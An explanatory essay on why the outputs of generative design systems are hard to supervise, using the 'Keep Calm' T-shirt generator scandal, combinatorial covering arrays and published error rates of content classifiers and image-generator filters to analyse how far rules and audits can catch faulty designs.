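# Why the outputs of generative design systems are hard to monitor, and what this does to human supervision

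## Generative design systems and the ways people supervise them

A generative design system is software that produces designs, such as slogans, pictures, advertisements, game levels or machine parts, from choices that a person makes in advance. Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024), in *Are generative design tools creative?*, trace the idea to Mitchell's work on architecture in 1975, and count 288 publications with the phrase "generative design" in 2022, up from 80 in 2017. They note that the field has no agreed definition. Some writers distinguish systems by the input they need or the number of designs they return. Peckham and colleagues prefer a wide definition, covering any computational approach that "uses algorithms to generate designs", which includes image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as well as engineering packages. The wide definition suits the question of supervision because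 all these systems can produce far more designs than anyone will look at, which makes them hard to supervise.

Here, "generator" means the program or model that turns settings, instructions and chance into designs. A setting is any variable that a person or program fixes before the generator produces a design, such as a word list, a prompt, a load or a style.

### Four generators

The simplest kind fills a template from word lists. Michael Fowler, founder of the small T-shirt company Solid Gold Bomb, wrote one to parody the British wartime poster "Keep Calm and Carry On". His program kept the opening words and added a verb and a short ending such as "On", "Off", "Him" or "Her". In the statement reprinted in Junkee's *These ‘Keep Calm And Hit Her’ T-Shirts Aren’t Going Over Well*, Fowler said that he had cut a list of 202,000 words to around 1,100 and used slightly more than 700 of them, with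 16 endings. His settings were these lists and the styles, colours and sizes of the shirts. It is unclear whether the program chose words at random. CNN Money (2013) described a random pairing of words, but Fowler mentioned only scripts that called the lists, and a program could produce all of the roughly 11,200 possible slogans without randomness. Each output was a picture of a shirt, and the company printed the shirt only when a customer ordered it. A new design therefore cost almost nothing, and the company's catalogue grew from 1,000 items to more than 10 million, including shirts that read "Keep Calm and Hit Her" and "Keep Calm and Knife Her".

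Game studios and researchers use generators to build levels. *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution* (2021) describes one with ten settings that works on a 15-by-15 grid. The user sets the probability that each square becomes a rock, from 0.1 to 0.4, so the first pass lays about 22 to 90 rocks on average. One to three further passes refine the pattern. The program then checks that a player could get from any free square to any other, and if not, it lays the rocks again. It places trees next by a similar procedure, followed by the base and the player's starting position. One of the ten settings is the seed, a number from 1 to 9,999 that starts the program's sequence of random numbers, so the same ten values always give the same level. Changing only the seed can produce up to 9,999 different levels.

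Engineering software searches for the shape of a part, and each output is a finished shape. The engineer states where the part must attach, what space it may fill and what loads it must carry. The program typically divides that space into small cells and adds or removes cells according to limits on stress. Peckham and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile phone stand from Autodesk's Fusion 360. Such a search may involve no chance, but some methods rely on it. A genetic algorithm, for example, varies its candidates at random and keeps the better ones.

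The last kind of system makes images from text, and each output is one picture. The user writes a prompt, and a typical model starts from random noise, which is set by a seed, and refines it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. In *PromptPaint* (2023), a study of a paint-like interface to such a model, results varied with the seed, and participants said it would sometimes help to see several side by side. Peckham and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "mobile phone stand" and remarked that "mobile" seemed to apply to the stand as well as the phone in the resulting design.

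### Many acceptable answers

Much of the older advice on working with AI concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into groups. A classifier might label scans as showing a tumour or not, and each label can be checked against a right answer. A generator, by contrast, may produce many different outputs for one input, and many of them may be valid. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference generative variability. If someone asks for an illustration of a bunny with a carrot, thousands of different pictures would do, but not one that leaves out the carrot or that the user finds ugly.

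Weisz and colleagues regard this variability as a core strength because it lets people explore a range of possibilities. Artists have long agreed. *Steering Large Text-to-Image Model for Abstract Art Synthesis* (2024) places generative art between full control and total chaos, with the artist searching for the right spot. An artist at a screen sees each picture and can discard it, but someone responsible for a generator that publishes automatically has no chance to do so, and one good result is weak evidence about the next. Weisz and colleagues cite a measure from code translation that counts a model as successful if any one of several attempts passes a set of tests. This is adequate for a programmer who needs one working translation, but not for a supervisor, since a single bad design among the hundreds published may be enough to cause harm.

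A test placed between a generative design system and the public gives a yes-or-no verdict on each output, and it can err by stopping a good design or passing a bad one. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) claims that false positives and false negatives have no meaning in generative use. This is true of the generator, because a picture is not a verdict, but the terms do apply to the test. The supervisor therefore faces a classification problem, which is awkward because the right answers depend on what people would accept. A better model would not remove this problem. The paper distinguishes flaws in an output, such as a bug in generated code, from mismatches between what the user wanted, what the prompt expressed and what the model made, and it argues that the mismatches would remain even if the flaws disappeared.

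### The basic terms, in one small shop

A generator's output space is the set of all designs it could produce, including any it never has. For example, a hypothetical shop that makes slogans by combining each of 50 verbs with each of 20 endings once has an output space of 1,000 slogans. Researchers on game levels use the term "generative space" in much the same sense, as *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) does. A person could list all of the shop's slogans, but nobody could list every image that an image model could produce.

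A fault is an output that the people responsible would have rejected had they seen it. The prevalence of faults is their share of all outputs. If the owner would reject 20 of the 1,000 slogans after reading them all, the prevalence is 2%. This definition depends on a judgement that nobody has yet made, and outsiders may doubt the owner's claim about what he would have rejected. Fowler, for example, said that his company had never intended even poor-taste humour, but Junkee responded with a picture of another of its shirts, still on sale, that read "no fat chicks".

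A rule is a test that someone states in advance and a machine applies to a request or an output. It can be as simple as a list of banned words or as complex as a trained classifier with a threshold. The shop's owner bans three verbs, "hit", "knife" and "kick". Each appears with 20 endings, so the rule flags 60 slogans. Suppose 15 of these are faults and the other 45, including "Keep Calm and Kick Off", are harmless. The rule misses the remaining five faults because they come from an interaction between two settings, a verb that seems harmless on its own and one particular ending that makes it offensive.

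| | Faults | Acceptable slogans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Rule lets pass | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of faults that a test flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, here 935 of 980, or about 95%. Even with these rates, three of every four slogans the rule stops are acceptable, and five faulty ones go on sale.

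An audit is a planned examination of outputs meant to support a claim about the generator as a whole. The owner could audit the slogans by picking 100 of the 1,000 at random, judging each against a written standard and using the number that fail to estimate the prevalence of faults. Scrolling through the shop's front page is not an audit, because the slogans there may differ from the rest. The owner also has to specify in the plan which outputs the claim covers. This shop makes every slogan once, but a generator that draws at random may make some designs far more often than others. The share of faulty designs among those it produces can then differ substantially from their share of the output space.

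### Three points at which a person can step in

People can first supervise a generative design system when they choose its settings, before any design exists. Fowler did this when he cut his word list. He made his last cut, from about 1,100 words to some 700, for the look of the shirts, because long words would have spoiled their resemblance to the poster. He told CNN Money that he had not gone over the verbs carefully. Supervising through settings takes little work, because one decision about one verb applies to 16 slogans in every colour and size, but the person has to predict the designs from the settings.

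A person can also examine individual designs before release. An engineer with one phone stand on the screen does this routinely, and can run a stress simulation on it too. At five seconds a design, one reader would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven working years, to check ten million designs, the scale of Fowler's catalogue. But the "Keep Calm" series reached its size by multiplying slogans by styles, colours and sizes, and checking the 11,200 slogans alone would have taken under sixteen hours. Given these numbers, it was fair for Junkee to ask why neither Solid Gold Bomb nor Amazon had any review process for the items. Where there are millions of distinct designs, a reviewer needs some way of choosing which to look at.

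The remaining way to supervise these systems is to examine designs after release, when an audit, a complaint or bad luck exposes a problem. The "Keep Calm" shirts had been on sale for about a year when, one Saturday morning in March 2013, Fowler saw his company's Facebook page fill with accusations and death threats. He deleted designs from his Amazon seller's page and refunded 20 new orders. Amazon still shut down his accounts, and his weekend sales fell from the usual 800 orders to three. Deleting a design works for a shirt that nobody has printed, but not for a badly shaped bracket already bolted into a machine.

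### Knowledge and power

Someone can be present at one of these points without being able to supervise the system effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. That person may adjust parameters, intervene while the system runs or reverse a faulty decision. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if he or she has causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through) and intentions that fit the role.

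Under a working definition based on the first two conditions, a person supervises a generator if they know what it produces and can stop or change it in time. Self-control and intentions also matter, but they depend mainly on the supervisor and the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses such problems partly by making the work motivating, and acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions. The size of an output space more directly affects the supervisor's knowledge and power.

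Knowledge and power can each be present without the other. For a year, Fowler could have deleted any design, but by his own account he did not know that the offensive ones existed. A shopper who came across one knew about it but could do little except complain. Power can also be only apparent. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. They also point out that a real option to override an output is worthless if it lasts for a split second, which is why the definition includes the words "in time".

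European law has a similar structure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text that Parliament approved in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They should be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly, which Sterz and colleagues match to epistemic access. They should also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system, which calls for causal power. Sterz and colleagues find a gap in the list: it never mentions the system's input, though understanding the input can matter just as much. For generators this is a serious omission, since the settings are often the only thing the supervisor handles. (A slogan shop would hardly count as high-risk under the Act; the article is useful here as a statement of what lawmakers think oversight consists of.)

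Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name "meaningful human control", a concept first applied to autonomous weapons. *Art and the science of generative AI* (Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2023) takes up a version that the artist Memo Akten adapted to AI art. Under this version, a generator must be able to carry out its user's intent and be predictable enough for the user to gradually learn to anticipate the results. If both conditions hold, the user is accountable for the output. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) distinguishes causal control, the technical ability to intervene, from normative control, which requires that the intervention be informed, justified and in competent hands. Someone who clicks "regenerate" fifty times intervenes each time, but may still be choosing only among the pictures that the system's default style makes easy to get. Cao's argument applies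 only partly to supervision, because it concerns authorship and expressly sets aside safety and accountability as the purpose of control in creative work. An artist might no longer know why she prefers one picture to another and still release nothing harmful. The distinction between the two kinds of control is still useful here, and it fits Fowler's year of unused power rather well.

These accounts disagree about responsibility. For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for averting a risk only if they have sufficient knowledge, power and self-control. Epstein and colleagues hold that people create generative systems and are responsible for their outputs, including unexpected ones. On a strict reading of the first view, Fowler was not responsible for preventing shirts he did not know about, though he accepted the blame. The disagreement narrows if one looks at the decision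 he did face. He had about 700 verbs in front of him and could have read them in about an hour, at five seconds each. Doing so would have given him both the knowledge and the power to avert the risk from verbs that are offensive with almost any ending. It would have helped less with verbs like "hit", where the offence depends on the word that follows.

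## Why the settings do not reveal the outputs

Fowler chose all of his settings and still did not know what words were on his shirts. At least four different things can cause this: settings that interact, chance, long chains of steps in which small changes grow, and input from users the designer never meets. People tend to blame "the algorithm" without distinguishing these causes, but a remedy for one may do little about the others.

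### Four sources of unpredictability

Settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. This can happen even in a very simple program with no randomness. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* includes the slogan "I Love Motionless Girls", from Idakoos, another shop that generated its designs. Nobody checking a word list would remove any of those four words. Sometimes people forget that one of the interacting values is a setting because it never changes. The Hustle, a business news site, describes a German computer consultant who generated more than 31,000 phone cases from a database of stock photographs, including pictures of toenail fungus and heroin spoons. A photo library has good reason to hold a picture of toenail fungus, and the fault appeared when the program combined it with the fixed setting,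 a phone case.

Chance enters through the seed. It is the easiest of the four sources to remove, since an operator who records the seed with the other settings and does not change the software should be able to make the same picture again. That helps in tracing a fault after a complaint, but knowing in advance that the seed will be 4,217 does not help anyone predict the picture.

Long chains of steps can make a program unpredictable without any chance at all. Suppose a program places ornaments along the top of a poster one metre wide. It finds each new position by doubling the last ornament's distance from the left edge, and subtracts a metre whenever the result runs off the paper. Starting at 30 cm, it places the next ornaments at 60, 20, 40 and 80 cm. Now move the first ornament a thousandth of a millimetre to the right. The error doubles at every step. After ten steps it is about a millimetre,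 which nobody would notice, but after nineteen steps one version has its ornament at 40 cm and the other at 92 cm. (Not every chain behaves like this. If each step halved the distance, the error would shrink away.)

A single yes-or-no check inside the program can have a similar effect. In the level generator described earlier, one extra rock in a narrow passage can make the program lay all the rocks again. Programs can also respond to each other's outputs. Baraniuk (2015), in *The bad things that happen when algorithms run online shops*, recounts how a biology textbook about flies came to cost over $23 million on Amazon in 2011. Two sellers had each set a program to track the other's price and adjust its own. Suppose that one program matches its rival's price and the other charges a quarter more. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but together they raise the price of a $50 book past $23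 million in the 59th round.

The last source is input that arrives after the designer has finished. The Hustle describes a T-shirt site, Sunfrog, that asks visitors for their name, city, date of birth, hobbies and job, and makes hundreds of shirts from the answers within seconds. The designer of such a site writes the templates but never sees what will fill them. A visitor may have an unusual surname, or may type an insult to see what happens. A designer can study the other three sources by running the program repeatedly, but has to guess what users will type, and the inputs that cause trouble are likely to be ones the designer did not think of.

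### Unforeseen outputs and random ones

A program that involves no chance can still surprise its owner. The "Keep Calm" program may well have been of this kind. Nobody foresaw "Knife Her" because nobody had worked out what the program's two lists would produce. People are surprised by such a program only because they don't yet know its output, and they can fix that by reading it once. That doesn't work if the program draws a new seed for every design, because past designs may not recur and future ones will be new.

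A random generator may still be predictable in bulk, because the distribution of its outputs, meaning how often each kind occurs, is quite steady. Suppose that 2% of the posters from such a generator are faulty. No one can say whether the next poster will be faulty, but a batch of 10,000 will contain about 200 faulty posters, and in 19 out of 20 such batches the number will fall between roughly 170 and 230.

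How useful it is to know the share of faults depends on how much harm one fault can do. A shop that can refund a spoiled poster may be content to know that about 200 will be faulty. If one poster can ruin the company, the owner needs to know which 200, and cannot learn that from the distribution. The share also stays steady only while the settings and the mix of users stay the same. If a shop that has always sold to gardeners starts advertising to football fans, its visitors will type different requests, and the share of faults can change even though nobody has changed the program.

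### A hundred million posters

Because settings interact, supervisors can't rely on approving each value, which is the most natural way to supervise through settings. Suppose a poster generator has eight settings: picture, verb, object, colours, typeface, border, sponsor's logo and paper. Each has ten values, so the generator can produce 100 million different posters. Reading them all at five seconds each would take about 139,000 hours, or some 70 working years.

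The eight settings have only 80 values in total. A careful owner might design one standard poster and then vary each setting in turn, keeping the other seven fixed. This produces 73 posters (the standard one plus nine variants for each of the eight settings), which take about six minutes to read. The owner has then seen and approved every value on a real poster.

Most combinations of values, though, have never appeared. Eight settings form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and each pair has 100 possible pairs of values, which makes 2,800 pairs of values. The standard poster contains 28 of them. Each of the 72 variants adds seven more, because the changed value appears beside seven standard ones. The total is 532, or 19%. The owner has missed the other 2,268 because no poster they have seen changes two settings from the standard at once.

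Suppose one picture shows schoolchildren and one logo belongs to a brewery. The owner approved the picture with the standard logo, which is a bank's, and approved the brewery's logo with the standard picture, which shows a mountain. Both decisions were sound, but the owner can't infer from them whether a poster with the brewery's logo under the schoolchildren is acceptable. That pair appears on a million of the 100 million posters, because the other six settings can vary freely.

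Approving all 2,800 pairs would not catch every fault either. There are 56 ways to choose three settings and 1,000 combinations of values for each, so the generator has 56,000 triples. Some of these may be faults even though every pair inside them is harmless. For example, "Finish Them" is a fine slogan over a plate of biscuits, and "Teach Them" and "Finish School" both go well with a picture of schoolchildren. But the owner would want to stop a poster with "Finish Them" over the schoolchildren, and 100,000 posters contain that triple. Most combinations will be harmless, but approving the parts does not reveal the exceptions.

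### The Solid Gold Bomb program, step by step

The T-shirts that Solid Gold Bomb sold on Amazon are a less clear case of this problem than they seem. The fullest description of the program by an outsider comes from Pete Ashton, whom Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE A LOT t-shirt* quotes at length. Ashton, who said he was guessing, describes a program that picks a verb and an ending, lays the slogan out in the style of the wartime poster, makes a picture of a shirt, submits it to Amazon with a stock description and starts again. Fowler's own statement agrees in outline, but describes building a large list of files on many rented computers rather than running one endless loop. In both versions, nobody reads a slogan between its creation and its appearance in the shop.

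The company explained itself twice. Its first statement, which Gizmodo reprinted, blamed "a scripted computer process running against hundreds of thousands of dictionary words". According to The Verge's *Amazon pulls T-shirts promoting rape and violence that seller claims were auto-generated*, the company also said that only one member of its staff had compiled the process. In the later, longer statement, Fowler took responsibility, said the list had been cut from 202,000 words to about 700, and conceded that some words were offensive "both individually and in combination". The second account is much more damaging, because a small shop could reasonably be expected to read 700 words, but not hundreds of thousands.

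The shirts came off sale in stages. Customers began complaining to Amazon's British site on Friday, 1 March 2013, and the shirts were still on sale several hours later. Washington Examiner (2013) reports that Amazon first disabled the "add to basket" button for the shirts, then removed them and the rest of Solid Gold Bomb's items at around two o'clock on Saturday afternoon. UPI (2013) found that "Hit Her" was still available on the British and German sites that Saturday, after shirts with the verb "grope" had disappeared. NZ Herald noted that "Knife Her" and "Punch Her" were still on Solid Gold Bomb's own site after another slogan had been removed, and the company said that they were in a "deletion queue". ABC News Radio's *T-Shirt Maker’s Controversial Slogan Ruins His Business* (2013) reports that Fowler dismissed his last three workers and closed the firm.

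Counts of the shirts range from 700 to 22 million, mostly because people counted different things. The lowest count, 700, is the number of verbs. The Verge also saw just over 700 variations on the company's own site, all of them a verb followed by "On". Combining 700 verbs with one ending would produce about that many. The Hustle writes that Fowler generated "about 700 variations", probably repeating one of these numbers.

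The 16 endings could have produced 11,200 slogans, but it is unclear whether every verb was paired with every ending. Junkee asked why there were no "Him" versions of the violent slogans and suspected that a person had chosen the pairs, but Gizmodo listed at least one "Him" version. The Verge found "Knife Her" in 29 colours and six sizes, or 174 versions. At that rate, 11,200 slogans would make about 1.9 million shirts, which is roughly consistent with Fowler's remark that the combinations ran "well into the millions".

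The Herald gives 8,425 as the number of T-shirts still listed on Amazon at noon on the Saturday, while Washington Examiner gives it as the number of other items by the company that Amazon removed two hours later. Both may be right, but neither says that all 8,425 were "Keep Calm" shirts. Boing Boing's figure of 529,493 covers all the company's clothing on Amazon, and The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pulls ‘Rape On’ Shirts* (2013) gives a similar figure of more than 540,000. If the company had only about 8,000 items on the British site, the half-million must come from other national sites or from counting colours and sizes separately. None of the reports explains the gap. The 22 million in Baraniuk's article refers to an earlier series of sports designs, many with people's names on them.

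### What a list of banned words would have caught

ChannelX (2013), a trade publication for online sellers, said that a marketplace could be expected at most to filter for keywords and take down offensive items once it knew of them. Press reports on these shirts name eight offending verbs: rape, grope, knife, slash, snuff, kill, hit and punch. A keyword filter banning all eight would have removed every offensive slogan that the reports mention, and at most 128 of the 11,200 slogans overall, or about 1%.

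That list was drawn up with hindsight. Someone writing it in advance would surely have included "rape" and "grope", which are unacceptable with any ending. "Punch" is less obvious, because "Punch In" is what workers do at a time clock. An owner who wants to keep "Punch In" and exclude "Punch Her" has to test word pairs. The same is true of "beat", which hardly anyone would think of banning. A filter that checks only that word must either block both "Beat Them", which is fine on a sports shirt, and "Beat Her", or allow both.

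The order in which the shirts disappeared is weak evidence that the company removed them one offending word at a time. Junkee reports that the company pulled the "rape" slogans after Amazon was notified and kept selling the others until more complaints arrived. UPI's report about "grope" and "Hit Her" fits the same pattern. However, a slow deletion queue could have produced the same order.

A pair test would also have been easy here, which weakens this case as evidence that large output spaces cannot be inspected. Only two settings, the verb and the ending, affected the wording, so testing every pair meant reading every slogan, which would have taken less than two working days. Reading only the slogans that ended in "Her" would have taken about an hour and exposed "Hit Her", "Knife Her" and every other slogan of the type.

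So the failure happened because nobody had the job of looking at the designs. Baraniuk reports that a huge proportion of Fowler's designs went live without anyone vetting them, and that Fowler later accepted the need for "an element of scrutiny". The omission is understandable, because new designs cost almost nothing and, as Ashton pointed out, a seller could profit from the few that caught on. An hour of reading might have cost more than any other step, but it would have cost far less than losing the company.

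### Testing combinations instead of designs

The poster generator can produce 100 million designs, too many to review in an afternoon however the work is organized. Software testers face the same problem and have a fairly promising solution. If a fault occurs whenever just two or three settings take particular values, a tester doesn't need to see every design, only a set in which every combination of values for any two or three settings appears at least once.

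Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions have to hold at once before a program fails. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They used a review of 342 medical device recalls, 109 of which had detailed enough records. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. A single condition can be enough for a serious failure, just as one bad verb was enough to produce the worst of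 Fowler's slogans. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4.

Testing every pair of inputs does not always find so many bugs. Kuhn and his co-authors also cite tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, where covering all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interface. Across studies, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that the share of bugs found ranged from 50 to 97%. For strong assurance, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values, but says that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

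Testers arrange the combinations in a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and every combination of the chosen size appears in at least one row. Suppose a poster can show a dog or a cat, in red or blue, with a plain or striped border. There are eight possible posters, but each one tests three pairs of values, so four can cover every pair: a red dog with a plain border, a blue dog with a striped border, a red cat with a striped border and a blue cat with a plain border. These four don't include a red dog with a striped border, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when those three values are combined.

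The saving grows with the number of settings. Each poster from the larger generator contains 28 of the 2,800 pairs. Covering them all takes at least 100 posters, because any two settings have 100 pairs of values between them and each poster can show only one of these. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives a bound under which 120 posters are enough for up to 13 settings of ten values. Covering all triples takes at least 1,000 posters. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, describes a construction that covers all triples of up to 12 settings of eleven values in 11³, or 1,331, tests. The poster generator has only ten values per setting, so its owner can replace the eleventh with any of the others and still cover every triple. The same construction also works for combinations of more than three values.

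| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest posters possible | Posters that suffice | Reading time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2,800 | 100 | 120 | 10 minutes |
| Three | 56,000 | 1,000 | 1,331 | under 2 hours |
| Four | 700,000 | 10,000 | 14,641 | about 20 hours |
| Six | 28 million | 1 million | 1,771,561 | about 2,460 hours |
| All eight | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | about 139,000 hours |

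A well-chosen set of 120 posters shows every pair of values, whereas the owner who changed one setting at a time read 73 posters and saw 19% of the pairs. A random set of 120 would miss any given pair about 30% of the time. If a reliable reader approves all 120 well-chosen posters, no pair of values is bad enough to spoil every poster it appears on. The brewery and the schoolchildren will appear together on at least one of them. "Finish Them" over the schoolchildren is a combination of three values and probably will not appear, because 120 posters can contain at most 6,720 of the 56,000 triples, or 12%. To be sure of seeing it, the owner has to read for two hours instead of ten minutes.

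We do not yet know whether design faults follow the same rule as software failures. The NIST studies cover programs that crashed or malfunctioned, and *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls its evidence "certainly not conclusive" even for those. Whether a poster is offensive may depend on five settings at once, or on something that is not a setting, such as that morning's news. A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure. NIST's *Our Research Program* explains that a test normally comes with an expected output, called a test oracle. No one can specify in advance what makes a poster acceptable in every case, so a person has to look at each of the 120 and notice any detail that is wrong.

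### Why free text escapes the method

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's argument requires that each setting have a small number of separate values and that the program's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events. The poster generator meets both conditions, and so did Fowler's program. In an engineering package, a load can take any value in a range, so the package meets the first condition only if testers divide the range into classes, such as light, medium and heavy. They then assume that a part which survives one load in a class will survive the others. This assumption is often reasonable for loads, but it makes the testing what Kuhn and his co-authors call "pseudoexhaustive".

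A free-text prompt has no list of values to test. If each word were treated as a setting, covering all pairs for a prompt of 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 would take at least 100 million prompts (10,000 × 10,000), as many as there are designs in the whole poster generator. These tests would also be organized by word position, but a word's effect on a picture depends on the words around it, as with "mobile" in Peckham and colleagues' phone stand, not on whether it comes fourth or ninth in the sentence.

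Sorting prompts into classes, as engineers do with loads, requires the tester to assume that prompts in the same class lead to equally acceptable pictures, and nobody knows whether they do. Even for prompts as similar as "a nurse at work" and "a nurse working late", the answer depends on the model, and the tester has to look at the pictures to find out. If users can also revise a picture over several rounds, the output depends on a sequence of requests, and the second condition fails too.

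Suppose the owner of the poster generator adds a seed with 9,999 possible values. By Colbourn's bound for settings of unequal size, the minimum number of posters that covers all pairs rises from 100 to 99,990. Most of that effort would be wasted, because a seed has no consistent effect from one poster to another. Seed 17 may produce a charming dog and a hideous cat, and the owner can't predict from either what it will do to a horse. To measure the effect of chance, it makes more sense to sample many outputs and count the faults.

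An owner can give up some of the free text by replacing a text box with menus. This restores a list of values, and with it the short list of tests. Fowler did something similar when he returned to business with a company that sells aprons. His program still generates the designs, but according to Baraniuk it now takes its words from published lists of the 1,000 most common names, so it offers no designs with rarer names. A person can read through the lists in an hour and a half.

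## Rules that screen requests and outputs

Fowler's published name lists limit what his program can produce. An operator who keeps a free text box has to screen the requests and the pictures instead, usually by applying a rule to each one automatically.

### What different rules can detect

The simplest rule checks the words in a request or a design against a list of banned words and detects only those words. Such a list could have removed the worst of the T-shirt slogans, but it cannot assess a picture without text.

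A rule can also test the finished design. The level generator described earlier checks whether a player can get from any free square to any other. Engineering software compares the stress in a part with what the material can bear, and a building checker might test whether a corridor is wide enough for a wheelchair. These tests work even on designs unlike any earlier ones, as long as someone has expressed the requirement as a number or a yes-or-no property and the design file contains enough information to calculate it.

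Developers train a classifier on many texts or pictures that people have labeled, until its scores roughly agree with the labels. The classifier then scores each new item, say between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks every item above a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier of this type with 13 categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. It accepts text and pictures, but seven categories, including hate and harassment, cover text only. A poster shop that relied on it would get no hate warning about a hateful drawing without words.

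Some newer models take a written policy as input. The operator describes in ordinary language what to block, and the model reasons about whether an item fits the description. The operator can then change the rule by editing the policy instead of labelling thousands of new examples.

Operators can also add a standing instruction, such as "show no brand names", to every user's request. They use these instructions for the same purpose as rules, and they write both without knowing what users will ask for. A standing instruction is not strictly a rule, though, because it changes what the generator makes without testing anything, so the operator does not learn from it whether the generator complied.

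### The argument against relying on rules

Rules that screen requests and outputs will miss some faults and block some good designs, because a rule tests only for what its author named or, in a classifier's case, had examples of. Whether a design is acceptable often depends on how its parts combine and where it will appear, and a generator keeps producing combinations that nobody named.

Rules could both block acceptable material and let through unacceptable material, yet do so too rarely to matter. Operators need to know the error rates before using this argument to decide what to do.

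New combinations are not a problem for a shop with 1,000 slogans, because its owner can list them all. Where a system does produce new combinations, they defeat a rule only when the combination itself makes the design unacceptable. A corridor 50 cm wide is too narrow for a wheelchair in any building, however new its design. Image models do produce new combinations in enormous numbers, though. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* reports the company's figure of more than 3 billion images a week. At that rate, a fault in one picture in a million would occur about 3,000 times a week.

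### How far trained classifiers generalise

The main objection to the argument is that trained classifiers can catch content that nobody specified. A model trained on thousands of violent pictures will flag many others with weapons, settings and styles that were not in the training set. Published test results give some idea of how large this advantage over a word list is.

OpenAI rates its free classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faults, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of faults that are flagged. The area summarises both over all thresholds. A score of 1 would mean that some threshold catches every fault with no false alarms. In tests on text from 2024, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Every category that adds a condition to a broader one, as threatening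 harassment does to harassment, scored lower than the broader one. This fits the claim that combinations are harder to detect, but narrower categories are also usually rarer, and rarity tends to lower the score.

How well a classifier generalises also depends on its training examples. OpenAI warns that classifiers like this one can be biased about certain demographic groups, because their training data often is. To correct this, it built sentences on patterns such as "X is selfish". In the hateful versions X was a group of people, and in the harmless ones it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 constructed examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The classifier improved because people had noticed a gap and supplied examples to fill it, which is close to what one would expect from the argument against rules.

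Models that read a written policy also miss harmful items and flag harmless ones. In a 2025 technical report, OpenAI gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two test datasets for the larger version of one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard. F1 combines precision and recall. If both were 82.9%, the model would miss about one harmful item in six, and about one in six of its flags would be mistaken. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

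Tech Policy Press describes a similar gap in the detection of child abuse images. Possessing such images is illegal in most cases, so some developers combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. Classifiers trained on real cases detect a broader range of abuse, because some of it does not fit those two signals. Training on examples can therefore work better than checking for a list of features, but only some developers can get the examples.

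### Filter results for image and video generators

Developers of image generators usually apply several tests in succession. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers first screen the user's request. A model that reasons about OpenAI's policies then checks the text and images that go into the generator, and checks the new picture before the user sees it.

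To test this system, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures from them. A machine grader, a model that labels outputs in place of a human, found that 685 of the pictures broke the policy, based on the consensus of ten judgements. The image check caught 598 of these (87.3%), and the prompt check would have caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, they would both have missed about 20, so a few of the forbidden pictures are probably hard for both to catch.

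Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture. In this mode, 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the two checks together caught only 87.5% of them, compared with 96% in the standard mode. The share of all pictures that broke the policy and got past both checks was therefore almost the same, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in the standard mode. OpenAI explains why fewer pictures broke the policy, but not why the checks caught a smaller share of them. A likely reason is that the thinking mode had removed the obvious cases and left the difficult ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter will catch the same share of policy-breaking pictures from one generator as from another.

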